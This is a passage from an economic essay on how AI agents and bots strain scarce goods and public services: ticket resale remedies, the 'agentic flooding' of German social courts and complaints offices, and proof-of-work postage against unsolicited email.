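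Most tickets are much less profitable than the one in the example. In October 2026, the US Justice Department sued REPS & Company, a San Diego reseller, alleging that it spent more than $1.3 billion on 18.5 million tickets and made nearly $121 million, or about $6.50 a ticket (Alston, 2026, *Broker Sued for Allegedly Buying 18.5 Million Concert Tickets for Resale Purposes*). But for one Beyoncé concert, REPS allegedly used about 1,300 accounts to buy 7,624 tickets and made $833,323 (Giacomazzo, 2026, *Ticket Broker Used 1,300 Accounts to Make $833K Off One Beyoncé Concert*). That is $109 a ticket and $641 an account, which is enough to pay for many fake identities.

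To see who gains and loses, suppose 40,000 people want one of the 10,000 tickets, and the most each would pay is spread evenly from $100 to $500. Exactly 10,000 of them would pay $400 or more, so the tickets resell for $400.

| How the tickets sell | Artist's revenue | Fans' gain | Resellers' gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At $400 | $4m | $0.5m | $0 | $4.5m |
| At $100, and resellers buy them all | $1m | $0.5m | $3m, minus their costs | $4.5m, minus resellers' costs |
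| At $100 by random draw, with no resale | $1m | $2m | $0 | $3m |

When resellers get all the tickets, fans are no better off than if the artist had charged $400. The resellers collect the $3 million that the artist gave up. Resale moves tickets to the people who would pay most, but if resellers spend more than $1.5 million competing with each other, even the random draw produces a higher total.

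### Charging what the tickets would resell for

In 2003 Ticketmaster, the largest American ticket seller, introduced a version of a position auction, in which higher bidders get better seats. Bhave and Budish (2017), in *Primary-Market Auctions for Event Tickets*, compared the auction prices with resale prices on eBay and found that the auctions eliminated resellers' profits on average.

Chicago Booth's *Why performers should have ticket auctions* gives figures from a 2013 draft of the research. Resellers would have made an average of $135.85 per ticket by buying at face value (the original price) and reselling on eBay, compared with $6.07 if they had bought at auction prices. Performers earned $16.9 million from the auctioned tickets, about twice the $8.5 million they might have earned at face value. Since $6.07 is an average, some tickets probably resold for less than their auction price,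 so resellers who bought at auction risked a loss.

An auction also removes the advantage of arriving first or refreshing the page. A fan's agent can bid up to a limit that the fan has set. Of the three remedies, only this one deals with both resellers and fast personal agents.

Yet NBER's *Performance Ticket Auctions* (2017) reports that auctions failed to catch on. One likely reason is that fans gain less. In the example, they gain $2 million from a draw at $100 but only $0.5 million when tickets cost $400. Budish makes a similar point in the American Economic Association's *Market design and live events* (2023) and suggests that artists who want to reward devoted fans could prevent resale instead.

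Many artists also think high prices are wrong, whoever collects the money. In November 2025, the singer Olivia Dean complained that ticket companies were allowing resale prices "completely against our wishes" and said live music should be affordable, according to The Music Network. An artist with that view probably wouldn't want to charge resale prices herself. Artists also have commercial reasons to keep prices low. A teenager who gets a cheap ticket may keep buying tickets for decades, and fans who blame a reseller for a $400 ticket would blame the artist if the artist charged it.

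An artist can compromise by auctioning only some of the tickets. In the example, suppose the artist auctions 2,000 tickets, then draws names for the other 8,000 at $100 and prevents resale. The auction price is about $400. It would be about $480 if the auction were the only way to get in, but losing bidders can enter the draw and have a 21% chance of getting a $100 ticket, so people bid less. The artist earns $1.6 million instead of $1 million, and four-fifths of the seats still cost $100.

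### Capping resale prices

A cap on resale prices reduces resellers' potential profit without raising the original price. If resellers obeyed a cap of 10% above face value, they could make at most $100,000 from the example's tickets instead of $3 million, before counting the cost of their bots.

Britain plans to go further. On 1 December 2026, the government promised to introduce a bill within weeks, having previously planned to publish only a draft in the current session of Parliament. DCMS's *Ticket touting to be banned as Prime Minister accelerates law* (2026) sets out the main rules (touts are what the British call ticket resellers):

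- nobody may resell a ticket for more than the original price plus unavoidable fees
- resale platforms may charge only limited service fees
- individuals may not resell more tickets than the original sale entitled them to buy
- resale platforms must enforce the rules, and companies that break them face fines of up to 10% of global turnover.

The bill isn't law yet, and Parliament may change it. The plan also covers social media companies, because resale could otherwise move to places like Facebook groups. In *Secondary ticketing market could earn an extra £24m from fans this summer*, the consumer group Which? bases its estimate on listings for 66 artists. Harry Styles alone accounts for £6.6 million of the £24 million.

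Ireland has banned resale above face value for many large events since 2021, and New South Wales in Australia limits the markup to 10%. There is little good evidence on whether these laws get more tickets to fans at the original price. A good study would ask people entering the venue what they had paid, and compare fraud reports before and after the law. Counting expensive listings on the big resale sites would not be enough, because the sales may have moved elsewhere. Resale companies, which have the most to lose from caps, warn that caps drive buyers to fraudsters. Some resellers might also get around a cap by selling a ticket at face value as part of an overpriced hotel package.

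In *How to Save Audiences $11 Billion on Live Events*, Shearer (2026) argues for limits on resale prices and platforms' service charges in the United States. Shearer estimates that these prices and charges together add more than $11 billion a year to what audiences pay, but this is an advocate's estimate. Still, Shearer's argument that fans don't need professional resellers to sell tickets they can't use is sound, because an exchange that works at the original price is enough.

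### Tying the ticket to its buyer

An artist who doesn't want to wait for a law can issue tickets that only the named buyer can use. This works if staff check names, but at a stadium with 50,000 people and 100 entrances, an extra ten seconds per person adds 83 minutes at each entrance. Checking one person in ten takes a tenth of the time, but buyers of resold tickets would get in nine times out of ten, and many might take the chance.

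Fans who fall ill need a way to pass on their tickets. For their 2027 tour, Oasis plan to allow resale at the original price through Ticketmaster and Twickets, and may cancel tickets listed elsewhere. Promoters also moved to cancel more than 50,000 tickets for the band's 2025 shows, according to Hypebot's *Did the 2027 Oasis Ticket Pre-Sale Learn From Past Mistakes?* (2026). That was nearly 4% of the roughly 1.4 million tickets for the British and Irish dates.

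AI agents create a new problem for exchanges like this. If a fan can always resell at the original price, buying a ticket just in case costs almost nothing. An agent could buy tickets for three nights in each of two cities and sell five of the six once its user had chosen a date. A cap on resale prices wouldn't prevent this, because the fan isn't trying to make a profit. To discourage it, the exchange could keep a small part of the price of each returned ticket, or the artist could limit each person to one night.

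### Banning bots, or banning extra accounts

The main American law on ticket bots is the Better Online Ticket Sales Act of 2016, or BOTS Act. It forbids anyone to "circumvent a security measure" that a ticket seller uses to enforce purchase limits or queue order. It also forbids selling tickets that the seller knew or should have known were obtained that way. The law covers public events at venues with a capacity of more than 200, according to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces it.

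For years the law had little effect. The law firm Holland & Knight (2025) counted only one round of enforcement before 2025, against three New York resellers in January 2021. That changed after President Trump ordered the FTC in March 2025 to enforce the law rigorously.

In August 2025, the FTC sued Key Investment Group, a Maryland reseller that had bought at least 379,776 tickets in about 14 months, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2025). The FTC says the company used thousands of fictitious Ticketmaster accounts. The company replied that it used ordinary browsers rather than bots. In April 2026 a judge refused to dismiss the case on that ground, according to *FTC's BOTS Suit Survives Because Law Not Just About Bots* (Koenig, 2026).

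Another reseller, Elite Events, employed hundreds of people, many of them abroad, to buy tickets. The FTC alleged that the company used 75 accounts to buy 277 tickets to a Metallica concert with a limit of six per buyer. Each account averaged fewer than four tickets, so a seller that checked only the number per account might not have noticed. These cases have made the BOTS Act a law against getting round per-person limits, whether with software or cheap labour.

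The penalty in the Elite Events case was weak. In July 2026 the company and its owners agreed to a $10.7 million penalty, but they couldn't afford most of it and will pay only $300,000 unless they lied about their finances. That is about $125 for each of the more than 2,400 events in the case. If they made just $50 on each of their 277 Metallica tickets, that concert alone earned them $13,850. The order also bans them from using multiple accounts to get around ticket limits, which may hurt them more than the payment.

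Ticket sellers don't always want to keep resellers out. If a platform charged a 15% fee on every sale, it would earn $15 when a reseller bought a $100 ticket and another $60 when the reseller sold it there for $400. In September 2025, the FTC and seven states sued Ticketmaster and its parent, Live Nation, alleging that the company would "turn a blind eye" to resellers who broke its ticket limits (Claims Journal, 2025). The FTC also accuses executives of deliberately avoiding stronger measures against bots, according to *Ticketmaster Must Face FTC Ticket Resale Lawsuit Judge Rules* (Houghton, 2026). Ticketmaster says that it enforces its limits and that the lawsuit is misguided. A judge has let the case go ahead, so internal company records may show how hard Ticketmaster tried to enforce them.

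### Waiting rooms and pre-registration

In a typical online sale, people who arrive early wait on a holding page. When the sale opens, software lets them through a few at a time, often in random order. A random order removes the advantage of clicking first, but somebody with 50 places in the queue is still 50 times as likely to be let in first as somebody with one.

Bots can also ruin a sale without buying anything. In October 2026, more than 90,000 users joined the queue for an extra Garth Brooks concert in Kansas City. According to Hypebot's *The Bots Are Winning. Now Concerts Are Getting Canceled* (2026), Brooks's team said most were bots, which reportedly held tickets across the floor and lower seats so that fans couldn't buy them. Brooks cancelled the show. Ticket sites usually reserve a seat for a few minutes while the buyer pays. If each reservation lasts five minutes, bots can keep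 one seat off sale with 12 reservations an hour, or 10,000 seats with about 33 a second. Requiring buyers to enter a valid payment card before they reserve a seat would make that harder.

Pre-registration gives the seller days rather than seconds to look for fake accounts. *Strict New Rules & Deadlines for Snagging Oasis 2027 Tickets* (Houghton, 2026) describes how Oasis used it for all 42 shows of their 2027 tour. Fans registered by 17 September, answered a trivia question and ranked up to three cities. Their email address had to match the one on their Ticketmaster account. The organisers then drew names and sent the winners personal codes for one of nine sale periods. There was no general sale, and standard prices were fixed in advance.

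The trivia question probably did little, since any chatbot can name the Gallagher brothers. Matching registrations to existing accounts is more useful because convincing accounts take time and money to create. Oasis avoided a repeat of 2024, when more than 10 million people queued for the 1.4 million tickets. But selling out doesn't show that the sale was fair, and the organisers haven't published how many tickets ended up on unauthorised resale sites.

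Registration alone can fail when bots submit false entries. Raye, a British singer, received 1.8 million registrations for a concert at the Royal Albert Hall, which holds about 5,000 people, and said resellers had used AI bots to flood the registration. Suppose 100,000 registrations came from real fans and the rest from bots, and each winner of a random draw could buy one ticket. The bots would cut a fan's chance from 5% to 0.28% and win about 4,700 of the tickets. As with a batch lottery for appointments, the draw is fair only if each person can enter just once or false entries are useless to resellers.

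Ticketmaster's Verified Fan codes didn't keep resellers out of Taylor Swift's Eras Tour. In a deleted post quoted by TicketNews, Ticketmaster said that only people with a code could join the 2022 queue and that they bought all two million tickets. Yet the FTC says a reseller, Key Investment Group, bought tickets for the tour.

### When the bot belongs to a fan

The BOTS Act doesn't mention the buyer's motive, so it could cover a fan who sends an agent to buy two tickets and then attends the concert, even though Congress didn't have such fans in mind in 2016. The law protects the queue and the ticket limit, and an agent that joins the queue once and stays within the limit seems to respect both. But if the agent opens ten browser windows to get ten places, or passes a test meant to keep software out, the fan may have broken the law even with no plan to resell. The law doesn't define "security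 measure", and the courts haven't yet settled how it applies to personal agents. Key Investment Group has argued that the FTC's reading could mean that anyone who uses more than one account is breaking the law, according to Meadowlands Media.

British rules from 2018 are more lenient towards fans. They make it an offence to use software to buy more tickets than the seller allows, but only if the aim is financial gain. The planned resale ban also wouldn't affect fans who use their tickets.

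Ticket sellers' own terms can be stricter than the law. According to ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Automated Purchasing (Anti-Bot Policy)*, Ticketmaster forbids using any automated tool to buy tickets or use its website, and the penalty is a cancelled order or closed account. Ticket companies are also connecting their listings to AI assistants. Chambers (2026), in *Machine shall talk to machine …. And in other news (06.11.26)*, lists SeatGeek and StubHub in ChatGPT, StubHub in Claude and Ticketmaster in Gemini. Most of these services help people find events. The sellers apparently welcome agents that use a connection they control, but may cancel a fan's order if their agent uses the ordinary website.

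DataDome, which sells bot protection, argues that personal agents give fans the same chance as resellers, but that depends on how many fans have one. In the example with 40,000 people, the first 5,000 with fast agents could buy two tickets each and leave none for the rest. As with restaurant tables, the advantage would disappear once everyone had an equally good agent, though traffic would grow.

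A person's place in an online queue would then show almost nothing about how much they want a ticket because, as with appointments, agents would do the waiting. Artists who want to reward devotion could reserve some tickets for people who have attended earlier shows or belonged to a fan club for years. Those records are harder to fake than a willingness to wait, but new fans don't have them, so most tickets should still go through a draw.

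### Which remedy suits which seller

An auction suits sellers who are willing to charge what buyers will pay, such as a promoter selling front-row seats or corporate boxes. It needs no queue and leaves resellers little profit. An artist who wants the money but also wants ordinary fans to attend would do better to auction a fifth of the seats than to raise every price.

A stadium act that wants to keep tickets cheap needs pre-registration, a random draw, tickets tied to their buyers and an exchange at the original price. Omitting any of these leaves a loophole. Without name checks, for instance, bots that win the draw can sell their tickets privately. Such an artist can reasonably accept a lower total value, as in the $3 million row of the table, because the total measures value by what people would pay. It therefore gives more weight to a mildly interested banker than to a student who has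 loved the band for years.

A club with 300 seats probably doesn't need any of these measures. If its tickets would resell for $20 more than it charges, resellers can make at most $6,000 per show, and most shows don't sell out. A limit of four tickets per payment card is enough. For the rare show that is sure to sell out, the club can collect names for a week and draw them at random.

Resale caps have to come from governments, because a single artist can't police every marketplace. They most help artists who already keep prices low. Bot bans help every seller a little by raising resellers' costs, but a ban is unlikely to keep resellers away when tickets resell for $300 more than their original price.

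## Customer service, complaints and government requests: reducing the load without shutting people out

Courts, benefit offices and complaints desks have to answer everyone, unlike a ticket seller, who can close the sale when the tickets run out. Long forms and phone queues used to limit the workload of these offices by making people give up, whether or not their claims were valid. When agents fill in the forms and wait in the queues, some of the new requests are groundless, and others come from people who had good reason to ask years ago.

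### Who gives up when asking is hard

Economists see some use in such burdens. In *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients* (1982), Albert Nichols and Richard Zeckhauser argued that an ordeal can steer help to those who need it most, because others won't put up with it. Suppose claiming a $100 benefit means standing in line for four hours. Someone who earns $10 an hour gives up $40 in earnings and claims, while someone who earns $40 an hour would give up $160 and so stays away. The office doesn't have to check anybody's income.

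If a difficult form replaces the line, the benefit goes to the wrong person. An accountant who earns $40 an hour completes the form in one hour and claims. The person who earns $10 an hour reads with difficulty and would need 12 hours, worth $120, so they give up.

American evidence is mixed. *Take-Up and Targeting* (Finkelstein and Notowidigdo, 2019) studied about 30,000 elderly people in Pennsylvania who probably qualified for food assistance but didn't receive it. Over nine months, 6% of those left alone enrolled, compared with 11% of those who received information and 18% of those who were also offered help applying. The people who enrolled because of these offers were less poor and less sick than those who enrolled unprompted, as Nichols and Zeckhauser's argument would predict. *Who Is Screened Out?* (Deshpande and Li, 2019) examined areas where the government had closed offices that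 helped people apply for disability benefits. The number of recipients fell by 16%, and the effect was largest for applicants with little education and moderately severe conditions.

*Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) reviews earlier research and concludes that friction disproportionately deters poorer, less digitally literate and otherwise vulnerable people. Even in Pennsylvania, the people who had stayed away were probably entitled to the money. An office therefore shouldn't assume that the old burden screened out the people it should have. People without an agent still face that burden, and they now wait behind more requests.

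### Eighty-four suspected cases

Schmitz and colleagues tried to find out where AI is already overloading public services. They define "agentic flooding" as a surge in the volume or complexity of requests, caused by AI agents, that substantially strains the service. They count ordinary chatbots with tools such as web search as agents.

They covered 13 areas of government in 12 countries. A language model proposed 2,288 services that might be affected and searched the web for evidence, and the first author reviewed the results. A case had to meet three criteria:

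- there is a plausible, specific way in which AI could make requests to that service cheaper
- officials or another good source describe a change in demand that this could have caused (rising numbers alone don't count)
- a government body or a reputable outside source attributes the change to AI.

Only 84 cases from 11 countries met all three criteria. In 58 of them, officials themselves said AI was involved. Courts and legal services accounted for 19 cases, regulatory complaints for ten and benefits for nine.

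The number of requests rose in 50 cases (60%), and requests became longer or more complex in 76 (90%). Both happened in 42. An office needs to know which problem it has, because its workload is the number of requests multiplied by the time each one takes. If 20% more requests arrive and each takes 50% longer, the workload rises by 80%. If the office then turned away all the extra requests, its workload would still be 50% above the old level.

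In 87% of cases, the main cause was AI-written text that people submitted themselves. Schmitz and colleagues found no sign yet of agents using government websites on their own. But officials are more likely to notice AI in letters than in a short form, which looks the same whoever filled it in. One of the German court cases in the collection included letters of more than 4,000 pages. The 90% figure may therefore exaggerate how often length is the problem.

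The collection can't show how much of the extra demand AI caused. Only 25 cases come with yearly figures, and some of those figures began rising before ChatGPT's release. The collection also doesn't compare these services with similar ones whose users lacked AI. It includes 84 of the 2,288 candidates, but this doesn't mean that 4% of services are overloaded, because the most common reason for excluding a candidate was that nobody had publicly blamed AI.

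Schmitz and colleagues argue that any other explanation would require many officials to have made the same mistake independently. The officials' agreement is some evidence, but they read the same news, and blaming AI is easier than admitting that an office is understaffed or makes bad decisions. The researchers call the effects so far moderate.

### German social courts

Germany's social courts decide disputes about matters such as income support, wheelchairs and parental allowance. Claimants rarely have to pay anything and don't need a lawyer. Schmitz and colleagues report that some of these courts largely blame AI for a 55% rise in caseload in 2025. But NRV (2026), a judges' association, gives that figure only for urgent proceedings in North Rhine-Westphalia. Justiz NRW's *Geschäftsentwicklung der Klagen vor den Sozialgerichten* (2026) shows that ordinary suits in that state rose by 9%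 to 66,308 after several years of decline, still below the 89,384 recorded in 2018.

National figures show the same gap between ordinary and urgent cases. The 2025 figures in the second row come from a survey by a judges' journal, reported in Walsroder Zeitung's *Sozialgerichte* (2026). The 2026 figures come from Sell's *Zwischen Ebbe und Flut* (2026) and cover only disputes with jobcentres, which pay income support to people seeking work.

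| Cases | Change in ordinary suits | Change in urgent applications |
|---|---|---|
| North Rhine-Westphalia, 2025 | +9% | +55% |
| Germany, 2025 | +10% | +47% |
| Jobcentre disputes in Germany, January–July 2026 | +19% | +125% |

The judges' association Richterbund Hessen reports in *Justiz im Wandel* (2026) that AI-written suits contain contradictory motions, invented court rulings and pages of irrelevant argument, so the judge has to work out what the claimant wants. Claimants almost always file these suits as urgent, which moves them ahead of older cases on which somebody's livelihood may depend.

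The backlog figures fit that account. In North Rhine-Westphalia, the number of unresolved ordinary suits grew by about 3,500 in 2025. New suits increased by 5,600, and the courts completed 3,300 fewer suits than in 2024. If they had completed as many as in 2024, the backlog would have grown by only about 300. Urgent applications may have taken up the judges' time, though a loss of staff would have the same effect.

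Some courts have coped with the increase in urgent cases. Sozialgericht Duisburg's *Pressebericht 2025* (2026) reports that the court's president attributes its increase largely to AI, but also that the average case took 13.65 months, down from 14.8. Urgent cases at Sozialgericht Gelsenkirchen still took less than a month, according to its *Pressemappe 2026* (2026). These figures predate the larger increase of 2026. In August, the president of the Federal Social Court warned that urgent cases could block the courts, as Rath (2026) reports in *KI-erzeugte Schriftsätze, die zu nichts führen*.

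AI is not the only plausible cause. Hesse's social courts received almost 20% more cases in 2025 and point to the weak economy and higher living costs (Sozialgerichtsbarkeit Hessen, 2026). Germany also replaced its main income-support benefit with a stricter one in 2026, and people whose payments stop have good reason to file an urgent application. Lawyers are scarce as well. According to a parliamentary question to the federal government (Bundesregierung, 2026), there are 1,619 specialists in social law, compared with 11,314 in employment law. For someone who can't find a lawyer, a chatbot may be the only help available.

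Richterbund Hessen says that most AI-written suits are currently unfounded, but most suits failed before AI too. According to Sell, about a third of the jobcentre suits that ended in 2025 led to at least a partial correction, as did a quarter to a third of the objections filed directly with jobcentres. In half of the successful objections, the jobcentre had made an error or left something out. Nobody knows the success rate of AI-written suits, because courts don't record who used AI.

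In Saxony, claimants won 21.2% of the suits that judges decided in 2025, down from 23.4% in 2024, according to Medienservice Sachsen. The rate was already falling before the surge, from 26.3% in 2022. Many of the suits decided in 2025 were also filed before the surge, because suits often take more than a year. Claimants withdrew another 5,643 suits, about ten times as many as were settled. Some of those people might never have sued if the benefit office had explained its decision clearly.

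More people are going to court without lawyers in the United States too. Futurism describes a study of lawsuits, excluding those filed by prisoners, in which the share that people filed themselves rose from a long-run average of 11% to nearly 17% by the end of 2025. If the number of suits filed by lawyers stayed the same, the number of self-filed suits rose by about 65%.

### Information requests and property taxes

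The Australian government considered bringing back fees for freedom-of-information requests, citing a wave of AI-generated ones. Opposition politicians called the plan undemocratic. A fee would discourage somebody from sending 500 requests, but it would also charge a citizen who wants to know why the government approved a mine next door. It would do little about a single request that covers ten years of emails. An agency needs to limit the hours it spends searching for any one request to deal with that problem.

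Schmitz and colleagues list the Australian fee among responses that "appear effective", but elsewhere they say only that the government considered it. They also say they didn't measure whether any response worked. Their optimism about fees is therefore based on earlier surges in demand, not on the 84 cases.

In the Dutch case, companies file objections for homeowners against the property values that municipalities use for taxes. The companies make their money from the costs that the municipality has to reimburse when an objection succeeds. If, for example, a lower valuation saves the homeowner €40 and earns the company €300, the company has a reason to object to every valuation in the street, and AI makes each objection cheaper to write.

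According to Schmitz and colleagues, a targeted reform stopped such companies from collecting fees on certain types of requests. Homeowners could still object themselves. This kind of remedy deserves more attention because it reduces mass filing without making it harder for people to defend their own interests. It doesn't stop homeowners from having their own agents object every year, but each homeowner's objections would cover only one house.

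### Complaints to companies

Most of the evidence on private companies is anecdotal. Daniel Edelson (2026), writing in Hebrew for the news site ynet, interviewed New York restaurateurs about complaints that customers write with AI. An executive at a large restaurant group guesses that chatbots write half of the complaints she receives. A typical one has seven polished paragraphs about a delay in seating and demands a formal explanation and compensation. One diner in Brooklyn finished every course, left a 20% tip and emailed five minutes later to demand a full refund.

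AI also makes it easier to keep arguing. One restaurant customer who received an apology but no money replied within minutes with another long email, which still included the chatbot's introduction. If a complaint takes four rounds instead of one, the restaurant has four times as many emails to answer from the same number of unhappy customers. A company that counts only new complaints would miss the increase.

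Restaurants have started to use AI to respond to complaints. This saves staff time, but if the customer also uses an AI agent, the two programs can exchange long letters indefinitely. The exchange would end sooner if the restaurant gave a decision after the first message and offered one review by a person.

Phone calls and payment disputes from agents could cost companies more than emails do. A ten-minute call takes up ten minutes of an employee's time, even if the caller is software that can wait on hold all day. When a customer disputes a card payment, the merchant usually has to supply evidence by a deadline. There is still no good public count of how many calls or disputes come from agents. Companies could produce one by asking callers whether they are automated, as long as saying yes doesn't lead to worse service.

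### Remedies, from fast to slow

The fastest ways to reduce the load tend to shut people out. Governments had responded in 56% of the cases that Schmitz and colleagues collected. They made requests harder to submit in 14 cases, made small changes to the service in 13 and introduced AI tools in 21.

| Remedy | Effect on number | Effect on length | Typical speed | Who may lose out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
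| Fee | Reduces it | None, unless the fee is per page | Weeks, if the law allows it | People short of money |
| Limit on requests | Stops repeat filing | None without a page limit | Weeks or months | People with several real problems |
| Closing digital routes | Reduces it | Some | Weeks | Disabled people and those far from an office |
| Structured form | May increase it | Reduces it | Months, or years for courts | People whose problem doesn't fit the form |
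| AI triage | None | None, but saves reading time | Months for simple tools | People whose valid request the software misjudges |
| Automatic payment | Removes the need to ask | Removes the need to ask | Often years | People missing from the records |

In November 2026, the German states of Saxony and Hesse proposed a fee for social courts, and a welfare association objected (Deutschlandfunk, *Immer mehr KI-Klagen an Sozialgerichten*, 2026). The state justice ministers are now examining whether people who file AI-written urgent applications should pay part of the cost (Schebitz, *Justizministerkonferenz 2026*, 2026). They haven't adopted such a charge, which taz (2026) calls a "protective fee".

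Such a fee would be hard to design. Courts can't reliably tell who used AI, and people would deny using it to avoid a fee charged only to AI users. A fee for everyone would also apply to people who file urgently because they can't pay the rent. Exempting people on income support would spare them, but it would also exempt a large part of the caseload. At the social appeal court for Berlin and Brandenburg, disputes over income support for jobseekers made up about 37% of cases in 2025 (Landessozialgericht Berlin-Brandenburg, 2026). In many countries, the law also forbids charging people to apply for welfare.

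German law lets people ask a benefit office to review an old decision after the deadline for objecting has passed. In November 2025, the conference of state justice ministers asked the federal government to consider a time limit for these requests, a ban on them once a court has ruled, and a duty to give reasons (Justizministerkonferenz, 2025). The ban would stop people from reopening the same dispute but still let everyone bring it once. The duty to give reasons could add to the offices' workload, because a chatbot can write ten pages of reasons in seconds.

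To reduce length, an office could ask for a one-page summary and let people attach their evidence. Staff should still read the attachments when the summary raises a serious point, since people without lawyers often leave out the most important fact. Per-person limits also require a reliable way to tell people apart.

**Closing digital routes.** Requiring paper discourages long letters as well as frequent ones. Printing 4,000 pages at five cents each costs €200. But staff then have to open and scan the post, and people who can't easily print, travel or write by hand may give up. Authorities can instead block only certain internet addresses, as Japanese authorities did during a public consultation. That can quickly stop one source of mass submissions, but it may also block other people who share the address.

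Jens Blüggel, president of North Rhine-Westphalia's higher social court, wants simple applications and more dialogue, ntv reports in *Sags doch einfach!* ("Just say it!", 2026). A structured form could ask for the date of the decision, what the person wants changed, why, and when their money will run out. The last answer would help a judge find the applications that can't wait.

NRV proposes a simple digital route into the social courts, with help for those who need it. Without that help, a digital form can become like the difficult form in the earlier example. Changing how people file a lawsuit usually takes legislation. In *Experimentierklauseln in den Prozessordnungen der Fachgerichtsbarkeiten* (2026), the justice ministers called for laws that would let specialist courts try out new digital procedures, as civil courts already can.

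**AI triage.** Software can sort requests, find the relevant documents and summarise long letters. The justice ministers say in *KI-Einsatz im Zivilprozess effektiv gestalten* (2026) that it can help judges organise files and compare the parties' arguments, especially when thousands of similar civil cases arrive. Triage cuts the time staff spend on each request, so it helps with both kinds of surge, but it doesn't reduce the number of requests or make them shorter.

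The danger is in letting software refuse people. Suppose a company receives 1,000 claims for a $12 refund, of which 300 are valid, and its software misjudges 5% of the valid claims and 5% of the invalid ones. It wrongly rejects 15 customers and wrongly pays 35. The wrong payments cost only $420, but the 15 rejected customers may never learn that a program misread their letters. The company can let the software approve small claims and have a person review any it would reject. Courts and benefit offices have even more reason to do this, and laws often restrict automated decisions.

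**Automatic payment.** The best way to handle some requests is to make them unnecessary. Suppose a phone company overcharges 100,000 customers by $12 each, and each complaint costs $6 to handle. If 5% complain, the company pays $60,000 in refunds and $30,000 in handling. If agents raise the share to 60%, it pays $720,000 in refunds and $360,000 in handling, a total of $1.08 million. Refunding everyone automatically would cost slightly more, at $1.2 million, but it becomes cheaper once more than two-thirds of customers complain. Agents could push companies towards paying what they owe without being asked, though a regulator could require it sooner.

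Governments can do the same when they already hold the necessary records, such as those on income or births. The obstacle is often money as well as technology. Schmitz and colleagues note that Britain's Department for Work and Pensions bases its benefit budgets on how many eligible people have claimed in the past. If agents help the remaining eligible people claim, the department needs a bigger budget. If the government won't provide one, it may cut the benefit or narrow eligibility, and people who were already claiming would lose money.

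### A complaints office chooses

A hypothetical complaints office receives 1,000 complaints a week about wrong bills, of which 400 are valid. Most are now long AI-written letters that take 45 minutes each to handle. The office therefore needs 750 staff hours a week but has only 500, so 333 complaints join the backlog each week. The office is considering two remedies.

The first is a $20 fee, which it would refund if it upheld the complaint. Suppose the fee deters 360 of the 600 people with invalid complaints. It also deters 60 of the 400 with valid ones, because they don't have $20 to spare or aren't sure they will win. Collecting and refunding the money adds three minutes per complaint.

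The second is a structured form that asks for the account number, the disputed amount and the reason. It cuts the time per complaint to 20 minutes. Another 100 people with valid complaints and 60 with invalid ones come forward because the form is easier than writing a letter. One person in ten needs half an hour of help by phone, which adds an average of three minutes per complaint.

| Weekly figures | No change | $20 refundable fee | Structured form |
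|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints | 1,000 | 580 | 1,160 |
| Valid complaints | 400 | 340 | 500 |
| Staff time per complaint | 45 min | 48 min | 23 min |
| Staff hours needed | 750 | 464 | 445 |

Either the fee or the form brings the work within 500 hours. The office resolves 340 valid complaints a week with the fee and 500 with the form. If the average valid complaint is worth $150, customers get $24,000 more every week with the form, but an office that judged the remedies by how many complaints they prevented would choose the fee.

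The fee could start next week, however, while the form would take 12 weeks to build. Until the form is ready, the office could hire temporary staff to cover the missing 250 hours a week, which would cost $105,000 at $35 an hour. The fee would avoid this expense, but over the 12 weeks it would deter 720 people with valid complaints, who would lose a total of $108,000. The temporary staff are therefore worth paying for, even before counting the $57,600 in fees that people with unsuccessful complaints would lose. Extra staff are also less likely than extra recruiters to attract new requests, because they don't create more billing errors.

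If the office can't get money for temporary staff, it should at least keep the first complaint free. It could charge the $20 only when someone asks for a second review of the same bill, and automatically exempt customers who already receive a low-income discount so they don't have to fill in another form.

The office should test the form before relying on these numbers. For a month, it could send a random half of complainants to the form and let the others write freely, then compare staff time, the share of valid complaints and how many people abandon the form partway through. At 1,160 complaints a week, staff can keep up only if each complaint takes them less than about 26 minutes, including phone help. If the test shows 30 minutes, the office needs to simplify the form or add staff.

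The choice would be different if the letters were already short. Suppose 2,000 complaints arrived each week and each took 20 minutes to handle, for a total of 667 hours. A form that saved no time but brought in 16% more complaints would raise the total to 773 hours. The office would do better to check the bills for the errors behind the complaints and have the company refund every affected customer at once.

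## Unsolicited messages: making the sender bear a cost

Unlike a complaints office, people who receive sales messages from strangers don't have to answer them. They can delete a message, so they mainly lose the time it takes to see that it isn't worth reading. AI agents increase that time because they can make every message in a mass mailing look to its recipients as if a person wrote it just for them.

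### A mass mailing that looks personal

Suppose a software seller's agent finds 10,000 managers, reads what each has recently said in public and emails each of them about it. The emails cost two cents each, or $200 in total, and lead to one sale that earns $1,000. The seller makes $800, or eight cents an email. If each manager earns $30 an hour and spends 15 seconds on the email, together they lose time worth $1,250. Unless the one buyer gains more than $450, the campaign does more harm than good. Writing the emails by hand, at five minutes each, would have taken 833 hours, so nobody would have done it.

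Filters could often catch older mass mailings because thousands of people received nearly the same text. Emails written by an agent have little text in common, so a filter has to rely more on who sent them and how earlier recipients reacted. As with cover letters, personal details no longer show that the sender made an effort. felixdoerp makes this argument in *Show HN*, without measurements, when introducing Captchainbox, a product that makes unknown senders do some work before their email arrives.

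Good public measurements of unsolicited messages are scarce. Researchers from Columbia University and the security company Barracuda estimated that AI wrote 51% of the spam that Barracuda detected in April 2025, but that share doesn't show whether people received more spam. Most published reply rates for sales emails, recruiting messages and calls come from companies that sell outreach tools, and their customers may not be typical. A falling reply rate is also hard to interpret, because it could mean that recipients are overloaded or that senders are choosing them less carefully.

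### Making the sender's computer work

*Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail* (Dwork and Naor, 1992) proposed requiring a sender's computer to solve a moderately hard puzzle for each message, an approach known as computational postage or proof of work. Someone who sends a few emails would hardly notice the delay, but a bulk sender would need a lot of computers.

In a later version called hashcash, the puzzle includes the recipient's address and the time, so a sender can't reuse the answer for somebody else. The sender's computer attaches one number after another to the puzzle and runs each result through a scrambling function until the output starts with enough zeros. Each extra binary zero required doubles the average number of attempts. The recipient's computer can check the answer with a single calculation.

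Laurie and Clayton (2004), in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work*, calculated how hard the puzzle would have to be. They estimated that a spammer's computer cost about $1 a day to run and that the spammer would want to earn another $1 from it. If advertisers paid a tenth of a cent per message, as they once had, spam would stop being worthwhile only if each computer could send fewer than 2,000 messages a day, which would require a puzzle that takes 43 seconds to solve.

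Spammers also used other people's computers, which they had infected with viruses. If they controlled a million of them, limiting spam to 1% of legitimate email would require a puzzle that takes almost six minutes to solve.

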